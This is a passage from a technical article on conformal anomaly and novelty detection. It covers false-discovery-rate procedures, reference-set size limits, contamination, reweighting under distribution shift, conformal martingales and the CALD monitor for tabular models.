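A reference set of ten million also has to be free of novel inputs. If the operator collects it from the same stream without checking, it will contain about ten of them. Another novel input with a similar score distribution then has only a 1/11 probability of outscoring all ten. Araz and Spannowsky point out that high-scoring contamination reduces detection without increasing false alarms. In their simulation, where signals made up 5 per cent of the reference set, only about 0.9 per cent of ordinary inputs had a p-value of 0.05 or less.

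Switching procedures does not entirely remove the need for reference data. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, compare procedures that use a reference sample with an ideal one that knows the distribution of ordinary scores. They prove that when N is well below M, no procedure that relies on a reference sample can in general both control the false discovery rate and detect as much as the ideal one. This is because a small reference set cannot show whether a score that occurs once in a million inputs comes from a novel input or a rare ordinary one. Benjamini–Hochberg comes close to the ideal when N reaches about M/α, or M/(αk) if at least k novel inputs are easy to detect.

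The requirement is manageable when reference data are plentiful. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies that tested 3.3 million local peaks in telescope data, using a similar number of inverted local troughs as the reference set. At α = 0.1, such a search could report as few as about ten galaxies.

### Five anomalies and ten anomalies

Hennhöfer and Preisach show how abrupt the limit can be with an example that has 1,000 reference points, 1,000 new inputs, an α of 0.1, and a perfect detector, which scores every anomaly above every ordinary input. The procedure needs at least ten inputs with the lowest p-value, 1/1,001. It always finds all the anomalies when a batch contains ten, but when a batch contains five, it finds them only 3.1 per cent of the time.

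The 3.1 per cent comes almost entirely from luck, because reaching ten requires five ordinary inputs to exceed every reference score too, which happens with probability close to 1/2⁵. So when the procedure finds the five anomalies, at least half of its alarms are false. The false discovery rate stays low because the procedure flags nothing in most batches.

Adding reference points can lower the success rate. With five anomalies, it falls from 3.1 to 2.4 per cent as the reference set grows from 1,000 to 1,100 points, because ordinary inputs become less likely to exceed every reference point. The rate then rises from 33.3 per cent at 1,998 points to 100 per cent at 1,999, because five inputs with the lowest p-value become enough.

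### Tests on eight data sets

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested whether the same limit applies to real detectors, using all 24 combinations of three detectors and eight tabular data sets. Each batch had 100 inputs, including five anomalies, and α was again 0.1. Flagging five inputs therefore required p-values of at most 0.005.

With 100 reference points, the lowest p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099, and even a perfect detector could find only 2.6 per cent of anomalies on average. No real detector found more than 4.3 per cent. With 250 points, the lowest p-value was 1/251, or 0.0040, so a perfect detector would have found every anomaly. The three detectors found between 72 and 93 per cent on the Shuttle data set but at most 11.8 per cent on any other.

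The table shows the results for the detector with the highest AUROC on each data set. Tail recall is the share of anomalies that score above 99.5 per cent of ordinary inputs.

| Data set | AUROC | Tail recall | Found, N = 100 | Found, N = 250 | Found, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 99.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| PageBlocks | 97.1% | 35.9% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 25.0% |
| Pendigits | 97.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
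| Annthyroid | 93.9% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 12.1% |
| Mammography | 88.4% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Satellite | 86.7% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 33.5% |
| Magic Gamma | 77.9% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| Campaign | 77.3% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

Adding reference points often helped little because most anomalies did not score high enough. A larger reference set lowers the lowest possible p-value, but it also raises the maximum score that an anomaly must exceed to reach it. The median share of anomalies that reached the lowest p-value fell from 22 per cent with 100 reference points to 5 per cent with 2,000. The limits also become stricter when few anomalies stand out. If only one of the five has a low p-value, the procedure flags that input only if its p-value is at most 0.001, instead of 0.005.

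Doubling the reference set from 1,000 to 2,000 points changed the share of anomalies found by a median of 0.2 percentage points, and by at most 3.3. Changing the detector could have a much larger effect, and on PageBlocks it raised the share from 3.2 to 25 per cent. AUROC was a poor guide for choosing a detector, because it averages over all thresholds and the procedure uses only the strictest ones. Across the 24 combinations, AUROC's rank correlation with the share of anomalies found was 0.43, compared with 0.92 for tail recall. Measuring tail recall requires labelled anomalies, which operators often lack.

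Hennhöfer and Preisach chose data sets on which the detectors had some success, so results on other data sets could be worse. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate nonconform on Shuttle, by far the easiest of the eight data sets. With α = 0.2, the software found 99 per cent of anomalies, and 18 per cent of its alarms were false.

### The same input in different batches

Because the limits depend on the whole batch, the procedure may flag an input in one batch but not in another. Using 2,000 reference points, Hennhöfer and Preisach kept one anomaly and its p-value fixed while adding ordinary inputs to the batch. The median probability of finding the anomaly was between 22 and 33 per cent in batches of 10, depending on the detector, and between 4 and 9 per cent in batches of 100. Splitting a stream into small batches can therefore make an anomaly easier to find, but the guarantee applies to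 each batch separately. If most batches contain no anomalies, a large share of all the alarms can be false.

The procedure also requires every p-value in the batch before any decision. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) notes that this does not work when the number of tests or the later p-values are unknown. A monitor that must respond immediately has to set each limit using only earlier results. The simplest way is to give each input its own limit and make the limits add up to α, which also bounds the probability of any false alarm. But with 999 reference points, no p-value can be below 0.001. If α = 0.1, at most 100 inputs can have a limit of 0.001 or more, so the alarm can never go off for the rest.

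More elaborate online methods raise later limits after each alarm, but this helps little if alarms are rare. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) describes existing methods as unsuited to anomaly detection and proposes one meant to keep its power when anomalies are rare.

Another approach applies Benjamini–Hochberg to a window of recent inputs at a stricter level. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) replaces α with α/(1 + (1 − α)/(Mπ)), where M is the window length and π is the proportion of anomalies. For a window of 100 inputs with one anomaly on average, this lowers α from 0.1 to about 0.053. Flagging a single input then requires 1,899 reference points instead of 999.

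### Possible remedies

The smoothed p-values of Laxhammar and Falkman's ship detector can fall below 1/(N + 1), but detection then depends on chance, as Hennhöfer and Preisach point out. With 999 reference points and one novel input in a million, even a perfect detector would give that input a low enough p-value only once in 10,000 attempts. Another method estimates the proportion of ordinary inputs and raises α accordingly. When 99.5 per cent of inputs are ordinary, an accurate estimate raises α by only about half a per cent of its value.

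E-values are an alternative to p-values. An e-value is never negative, and its average for an ordinary input is at most 1, so a high value is evidence of novelty. For example, an input could get an e-value of 1,000 if it exceeds all 999 reference scores and 0 otherwise. An ordinary input gets 1,000 with probability at most 1/1,000, so its average is at most 1. To screen M inputs, the e-BH procedure flags the k inputs with the highest e-values, for the largest k at which the k-th highest is at least M/(αk). This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, however the e-values depend on each other.

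This flexibility lets an operator average the results of several random splits, so the alarms depend less on any one split. The drawback is that an input with an e-value of 1,000 in half the splits and 0 in the others averages only 500. Lee, Popov and Ren avoid splitting by using full conformal e-values, and they can choose a different model for each input, which may break the guarantee with p-values. But their basic e-value is at most N + 1, so flagging k inputs requires N + 1 ≥ M/(αk), as before. Flagging one novel input in a million at α = 0.1 still requires about ten million reference points. They also describe a way to boost e-values that can add alarms without removing any, but it cannot remove the general limit that Mary and Roquain proved for a fixed score.

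An operator who knows where novel inputs are likely to occur can run fewer tests and so needs fewer reference points. Suppose attacks on a network are expected only during one known hour of the day. If traffic is even throughout the day, screening only that hour's inputs cuts the number of tests by a factor of 24 and the number of reference points needed from ten million to about 420,000. The monitor would miss any attack at another time.

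In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) learn such patterns from the new inputs themselves. Their method divides each p-value by a weight, which is higher where novel inputs seem common. This can break the usual guarantee, because the inputs are no longer treated alike. They therefore pair each new input with an extra ordinary one that gets the same weight. If the new input is also ordinary, the two are equally likely to have the lower weighted p-value. The method can therefore estimate the number of false alarms by counting the extra inputs whose weighted p-values are both low and below their partners'.

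Besides the calibration set, this method needs M extra ordinary inputs for a batch of M, so a batch of a million needs a million. It also adds one to the estimated number of false alarms before dividing by the number of alarms. At α = 0.1 it must therefore flag either no inputs or at least ten, even if only one is novel.

Adaptive methods such as AdaDetect use the new inputs to learn how novel ones differ. This can raise tail recall, and low tail recall was the main obstacle on most of the eight data sets, but the lowest possible p-value is still 1/(N + 1). In the simulations of *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022), AdaDetect kept the false discovery rate below its target, while two methods that estimated the distribution of the data did not. One new input in ten was novel by default in these simulations, but a classifier has much less to learn from when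 only five in 1,000 are novel.

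## What happens when the data shift

All the guarantees so far assume that ordinary new inputs are exchangeable with the reference points. The alarm is meant to detect inputs from a different source, which break this assumption. But ordinary inputs can break it too, for example when dust settles on a camera lens or winter replaces summer. Even if such a change is harmless, the limit of 1 false alarm in 1,000 no longer holds.

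Vovk notes that Leibniz objected, in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, that causes do not stay constant and so neither do probabilities. Even standard test data can violate the assumption that order does not matter. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2020) checked this assumption on USPS, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. If it held, a test result as extreme as the one he found would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

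### Outward and inward shifts

Suppose ordinary scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a score exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. If the highest of 999 reference scores is y, the false-alarm rate is R = e⁻ʸ, which averages 1/1,000 over reference sets. Now suppose the new scores change while the reference scores stay the same.

- Adding 3 to every new score multiplies the rate by e³, or about 20. The exceedance probability rises to 2.0 per cent.
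- Doubling every new score changes the rate from R to √R, which averages 2.8 per cent.
- Halving every new score changes the rate to R², which averages 2/(1,000 × 1,001), or about 2 in a million.

If the first two changes are harmless, an operator gets 20 or 28 false alarms per 1,000 inputs instead of 1. If they are faults the operator wants to know about, the alarm still misses about 97 or 98 per cent of the affected inputs.

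The inward shift is easier to overlook because it makes alarms rarer. The highest reference score is typically about 7. If a failing sensor halves every score, a strange input that would have scored 12 now scores 6 and raises no alarm. The false-alarm bound still holds, and an operator who checks only the number of alarms might think nothing is wrong.

The size of the effect also depends on the distribution. Adding 3 shifts the exponential scores by three standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of three standard deviations would raise the exceedance probability to about 41 per cent.

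### How large the error can be

A general bound follows from a short argument if the points are independent and the reference points share one distribution. Let g(x) be the probability that a score of x exceeds all N reference scores. Its average over the old distribution is at most 1/(N + 1). Since g always lies between 0 and 1, switching to the new distribution can change its average by at most δ, the total variation distance between the two distributions. Therefore

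P(exceedance) ≤ 1/(N + 1) + δ.

With N = 999, a distance of 0.05 raises the limit from 0.001 to 0.051. The true probability nearly reaches this limit if 1 in 20 new inputs belongs to a harmless new kind that scores above everything seen before. Collecting more reference points doesn't help, because it shrinks only the 0.001.

The bound can also be very loose, as the exponential example shows.

| Change to the new scores | Exceedance probability | Distance δ | Bound |
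|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Add 3 | 2.0% | 0.95 | 95% |
| Double | 2.8% | 0.25 | 25% |
| Halve | 0.0002% | 0.25 | 25% |

Doubling and halving give the same distance, but one multiplies the false alarms by 28 and the other almost eliminates them. The distance is also hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the densities of both distributions.

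*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that requires neither independence nor a common distribution for the reference points. For each reference point, the bound uses the distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after that point is swapped with the new one. The error probability exceeds its target by at most the average of these distances. If the points are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped points. When the reference points share one distribution, this bound is up to twice as loose as the one above, but it also covers a reference set that drifted.

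Barber and colleagues warn that an additive bound can allow a substantial increase in the error rate when the target rate is very low, as it is here. A multiplicative bound suits a strict alarm better, if the operator can justify it. If no score has become more than c times as likely as before, the exceedance probability is at most c/(N + 1), because each score's contribution to the average grows by a factor of at most c. Adding 3 to the exponential scores gives c = e³ and a bound of 2.0 per cent, which is almost exactly right. Doubling the scores gives no such bound, because the factor by which high scores become more likely grows without limit as the score increases.

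All these bounds still hold if we replace the distance between the inputs with the distance between the scores, which is never larger. For example, if a camera's new software changes the colours of its pictures but the score ignores colour, the false-alarm rate stays the same.

Barber and colleagues also measured the effect of drift on real data, using two and a half years of Australian electricity records. They predicted the transfer of power between two states with intervals meant to miss the true value 10 per cent of the time. The standard method missed 14.8 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the records into random order, it missed 10.1 per cent of the time, so the original order caused the excess. Transfers were noisier in the middle of the period than at the start, so intervals based on the earlier records were too narrow.

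### Clusters, random walks and trends

Suppose a reference set holds 1,000 medical images, 100 from each of 10 patients, and the new image comes from an eleventh patient. If each patient's images all get nearly the same score, the set has only about ten distinct scores. The new patient's score is the highest of the 11 with probability 1/11, so the false-alarm probability is about 9 per cent, as if N were 10. It can't be higher than 1/11 if the patients are exchangeable and each would supply 100 images, because the new image can exceed all the others only if the highest-scoring image from all 11 patients belongs to the new patient.

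A random split of the images would hide this problem. It puts images of the same patients in both parts, so a test on the held-out images would show the expected 1 false alarm in 1,000. An operator who expects new patients should hold out whole patients instead. Without assumptions about how images of one patient vary, it then takes 999 reference patients to prove that the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

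Dependence over time can have a similar effect. Suppose each score equals the previous one plus an independent random step, with upward and downward steps of any given size equally likely. Such a sequence is a symmetric random walk, and the setting of a poorly regulated sensor might wander in this way. The last score is the highest exactly when the last step is positive, the last two steps add up to a positive number, and so on back to the start. A theorem by the mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen gives the probability of this for any continuous distribution of steps:

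(2N choose N) / 4ᴺ ≈ 1/√(πN).

When the scores follow a random walk, the probability that a new score exceeds all N = 999 earlier ones is 1.8 per cent, which is 18 times the value for exchangeable scores. A walk of 1,000 scores contains about 36 records on average, compared with 7.5 for exchangeable scores. The records also come in runs, because the step after a record has probability 1/2 of producing another.

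If the steps are exchangeable, scoring them instead of the positions restores the 1 in 1,000 chance. But a sensor could then drift arbitrarily far from its normal setting without triggering the alarm, as long as each step was ordinary.

A steady trend too small to notice from one reading to the next can still raise the exceedance probability. If exponential scores with a standard deviation of 1 rise by 0.001 per reading, they rise by one standard deviation over a reference period of 1,000 readings, and the exceedance probability is about 1.6 in 1,000. If they rise by 0.01 per reading, it is about 1 in 100. At that rate, adding older readings to the reference set would not reduce the probability, because their scores are too low to have much chance of exceeding the new one.

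### Inputs that someone has chosen

The guarantee applies to an ordinary input that was not selected for its score. If someone looks through 100 ordinary inputs and submits only the one with the highest score, that score exceeds all 999 reference scores with probability 100/1,099, or about 9 per cent. An attacker could use this to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms.

An attacker who wants to avoid detection would do the opposite. In the earlier example of two bell curves four standard deviations apart, the alarm caught 77 per cent of strange inputs. If the attacker can compute the score, prepares ten independent versions of a harmful input, and sends the one with the lowest score, the alarm catches only about 12 per cent. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because it never covered harmful inputs.

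An attacker who can add points to the reference set can silence the alarm with a single gross outlier.

### Reference sets that contain anomalies

Anomalies can also enter the reference set by accident, for example when a few fraudulent transactions go unnoticed among the legitimate ones. For the strictest alarm, this hardly affects the false-alarm bound. An ordinary input can exceed the whole set only if it exceeds all the ordinary points in it. If 10 of the 999 reference points are anomalies, the probability that an ordinary input exceeds the whole set is at most 1/990, whatever the anomalies' scores.

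Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study alarms that do not require a new input to score above every training point. They prove that high-scoring anomalies in the training data lower the false-alarm rate, as in the simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, but low-scoring ones can raise it. With ten low-scoring anomalies among 999 training points, an alarm for the top 5 per cent would flag about 5.05 per cent of ordinary inputs.

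The larger problem is missed anomalies. Bashari and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-10 as ordinary inputs and six other image collections as anomalies, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The actual rate was 0.8 per cent when anomalies made up 1 per cent of the reference set, and 0.4 per cent when they made up 5 per cent. In the second case, the detector would have caught nearly twice as many anomalies with a clean reference set.

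Deleting the reference points with the highest scores removes ordinary points as well as anomalies. When Bashari and colleagues removed the top 5 per cent from a set with 5 per cent contamination, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6 per cent. Their method asks a person to label the 50 highest-scoring reference points and removes only the confirmed anomalies. This gave a false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent and caught 79 per cent more anomalies than using the contaminated set unchanged. Labelling 50 random points and keeping only the ordinary ones gives a lowest possible p-value of at least 1/51, which is too high to flag any point at this threshold.

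### Reweighting the reference points

If the operator knows how the mix of ordinary inputs has changed, weights can correct for it. In prediction problems, covariate shift means that the inputs have a new distribution while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each point a weight equal to its likelihood ratio,

w(x) = density of x among new ordinary inputs / density of x among the reference points.

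In the example of the tiles in a bag, every tile was equally likely to carry the last value. After a shift, the probability that a given value is the new one is proportional to its weight. The weighted p-value therefore replaces counts with sums of weights:

p = (w_new + total weight of reference points scoring at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all reference points).

Suppose 10 of a camera's 999 reference pictures show night scenes, close to the long-run share of 1 in 100, and the camera now takes half its pictures at night. A night picture has a weight of 50 and a day picture about 0.5, so the reference weights add up to about 999. A night picture that outscores every reference picture then gets a p-value of 50/(50 + 999), or 4.8 per cent. An alarm set at 1 in 1,000 therefore cannot flag a night picture, however strange it is. This is reasonable, since the operator has only 10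 night pictures for comparison.

Hennhöfer and Preisach describe this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 40 instead of 999. They caution that it is of little use for judging a particular alarm, which depends on how the weight is distributed among the highest-scoring reference points.

The method requires overlap between the old and new distributions. If the reference set came from a source that never produced night pictures, no weights could make up for their absence. The method also requires accurate weights. Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a bound on the effect of errors in weights estimated from separate data. If every weight is within a factor of 1.2 of its true value, a 10 per cent limit on the false discovery rate can rise to about 14 per cent.

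*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* suggests estimating the weights from a large set of unlabelled new inputs. If a monitor's new inputs include many anomalies of one kind, the estimate will treat that kind as newly common among ordinary inputs. This raises the weight of such anomalies and the lowest p-value they can get. The operator therefore needs new inputs that are known to be ordinary, or some other knowledge of what has changed.

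Barber and colleagues instead fix the weights in advance, without knowing the likelihood ratio. For gradual drift, they multiply a point's weight by a constant ρ, such as 0.99, for each step back in time. On the electricity data, this reduced the share of misses from 14.8 to 11.0 per cent. Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, fixed weights keep the full guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

This repair is much harder to use at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 10. If the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most ε per step, the excess error is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With a long history, the lowest possible p-value is 1 − ρ, so an alarm at 1 in 1,000 needs a ρ of at least 0.999. At ρ = 0.999, the bound on the excess is 2,000ε. Keeping that bound below 1 in 1,000 requires a drift of less than 1 in 2 million per step.

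Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from the data. Their method computes a p-value for each new forecast error by comparing it with weighted past errors. After every ten readings, it adjusts the weights to spread the recent p-values more evenly between 0 and 1. It also keeps the total weight high enough to produce the smallest p-value the user needs. In the experiments, that p-value was 0.01, which requires a total weight of at least 99.

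On seven collections of time series, with forecasts from the Chronos model, the method's average calibration error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for a conformal method without adaptation and 7.5 for a bell curve. These errors are small for an alarm set at 10 per cent but very large for one set at 0.1 per cent. The theoretical guarantee is also less direct than it looks, because Martinez Gil and colleagues take their bound from Barber and colleagues, who assume weights fixed in advance and say that weights chosen from the data require a modified bound.

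The method adapts quickly after a change. It flags the start of an abnormal period and then treats the new behaviour as normal, which spares the operator a long series of alarms. But a lasting fault soon stops triggering alarms, so it can be missed if nobody responds to the first few.

### Betting against exchangeability

A shift that affects every input slightly may never produce an extreme score. Conformal martingales can detect it by accumulating weak evidence over many inputs. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a prediction model needs retraining.

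1. Each new input gets a smoothed p-value from a comparison with all earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this even spread. For example, a gambler who expects low p-values can multiply the capital by 1.5 − p at each step. The average multiplier is 1 if the p-values are evenly spread, so the game is fair.
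3. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches a threshold c. In a fair game that starts with a capital of 1, the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality.

With a threshold of 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however many inputs the monitor checks. Fourteen inputs in a row, each with a p-value of 0.1, would multiply the capital by 1.4¹⁴, or 111, and set off the alarm, even though none of them would exceed all 999 reference points.

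Betting on high p-values can detect the inward shift that stopped the exceedance alarm from going off. The gambler now multiplies the capital by 0.5 + p. When exponential scores halve, the p-values average about 2/3 and the capital typically grows by about 14 per cent per input. Starting from 1, it reaches 100 after about 35 inputs. Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between a bet on low p-values, a bet on high ones and no bet, and keep moving a little of it between the three, so the user does not have to guess the direction of the shift.

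In one experiment, models were trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then given red wines without warning. With a threshold of 100, the median delay before the alarm was 29 red wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine. It was 70 when the score was the prediction error of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Calculating prediction errors requires the true ratings, which may arrive late or never. The advantage of using them is that they are not affected by changes in the inputs that leave the model's accuracy the same.

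The gambler tends to lose money while nothing changes. If the capital has fallen to 0.001 when a shift occurs, it must grow 100,000-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 100. The CUSUM procedure avoids this by comparing the current capital with its lowest earlier value. Its guarantee is weaker, since a false alarm will eventually occur, and the average wait for one is only known to be at least c inputs, where c is the threshold. Vovk and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 10,000 for CUSUM, and the detection delays hardly changed.

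*Conformal e-prediction for change detection* (Vovk, 2020) describes a simpler version that multiplies e-values directly and needs no random numbers. It limits the frequency of false alarms to 1/c only in the long run, and its bets cannot use earlier results.

A martingale tests the whole sequence, so it does not identify which inputs are strange. An alarm is not evidence that the shift is harmful, because with enough data even a trivial drift can make the capital grow.

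### Flagging only harmful shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes CALD, a monitor meant to flag a shift only if it makes a model less accurate. CALD is designed for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), pre-trained models that classify the rows of a table from some labelled examples, without further training. It examines a batch of new, unlabelled inputs.

1. It briefly retrains the last part of the network with two aims: to answer correctly on a small set of labelled ordinary examples, and to contradict its own original answers on the new batch.
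2. It records the remaining error on the labelled examples. If the new batch is ordinary, the two aims conflict and the error stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can contradict itself there without getting the labelled examples wrong, so the error is lower.
3. It repeats the procedure on batches known to be ordinary, and flags the new batch if its error is unusually low compared with theirs.

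The last step again compares ranks, but for whole batches instead of single inputs. With 50 reference batches and a target of 5 per cent, the proven limit on false alarms is 5 per cent plus 1/51, or about 7 per cent. This assumes that the ordinary batches are exchangeable and that the settings are fixed in advance. In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to help choose the learning rate, so the limit does not apply to those results. A learning rate fixed beforehand performed similarly on average.

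CALD was tested on 14 data sets, and a shift counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With a network called TabICL, CALD flagged on average 95 per cent of batches from the seven harmful shifts and 43 per cent from the seven harmless ones. A nearest-neighbour distance flagged 86 per cent of batches from both groups, so it detected shifts but did not distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

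Results varied widely around the average of 43 per cent. CALD flagged no batches from a harmless shift in income data, but it flagged every batch from another harmless shift in hospital records, where accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. It also flagged every batch of a bank's marketing data, though accuracy there had fallen by 4.4 points, close to the limit for harm.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The change in accuracy depends only on whether inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Without labels for the new inputs, the monitor cannot locate that region, and it also responds when inputs move elsewhere. CALD is also not designed for cases where the inputs look the same as before but the correct answers have changed.
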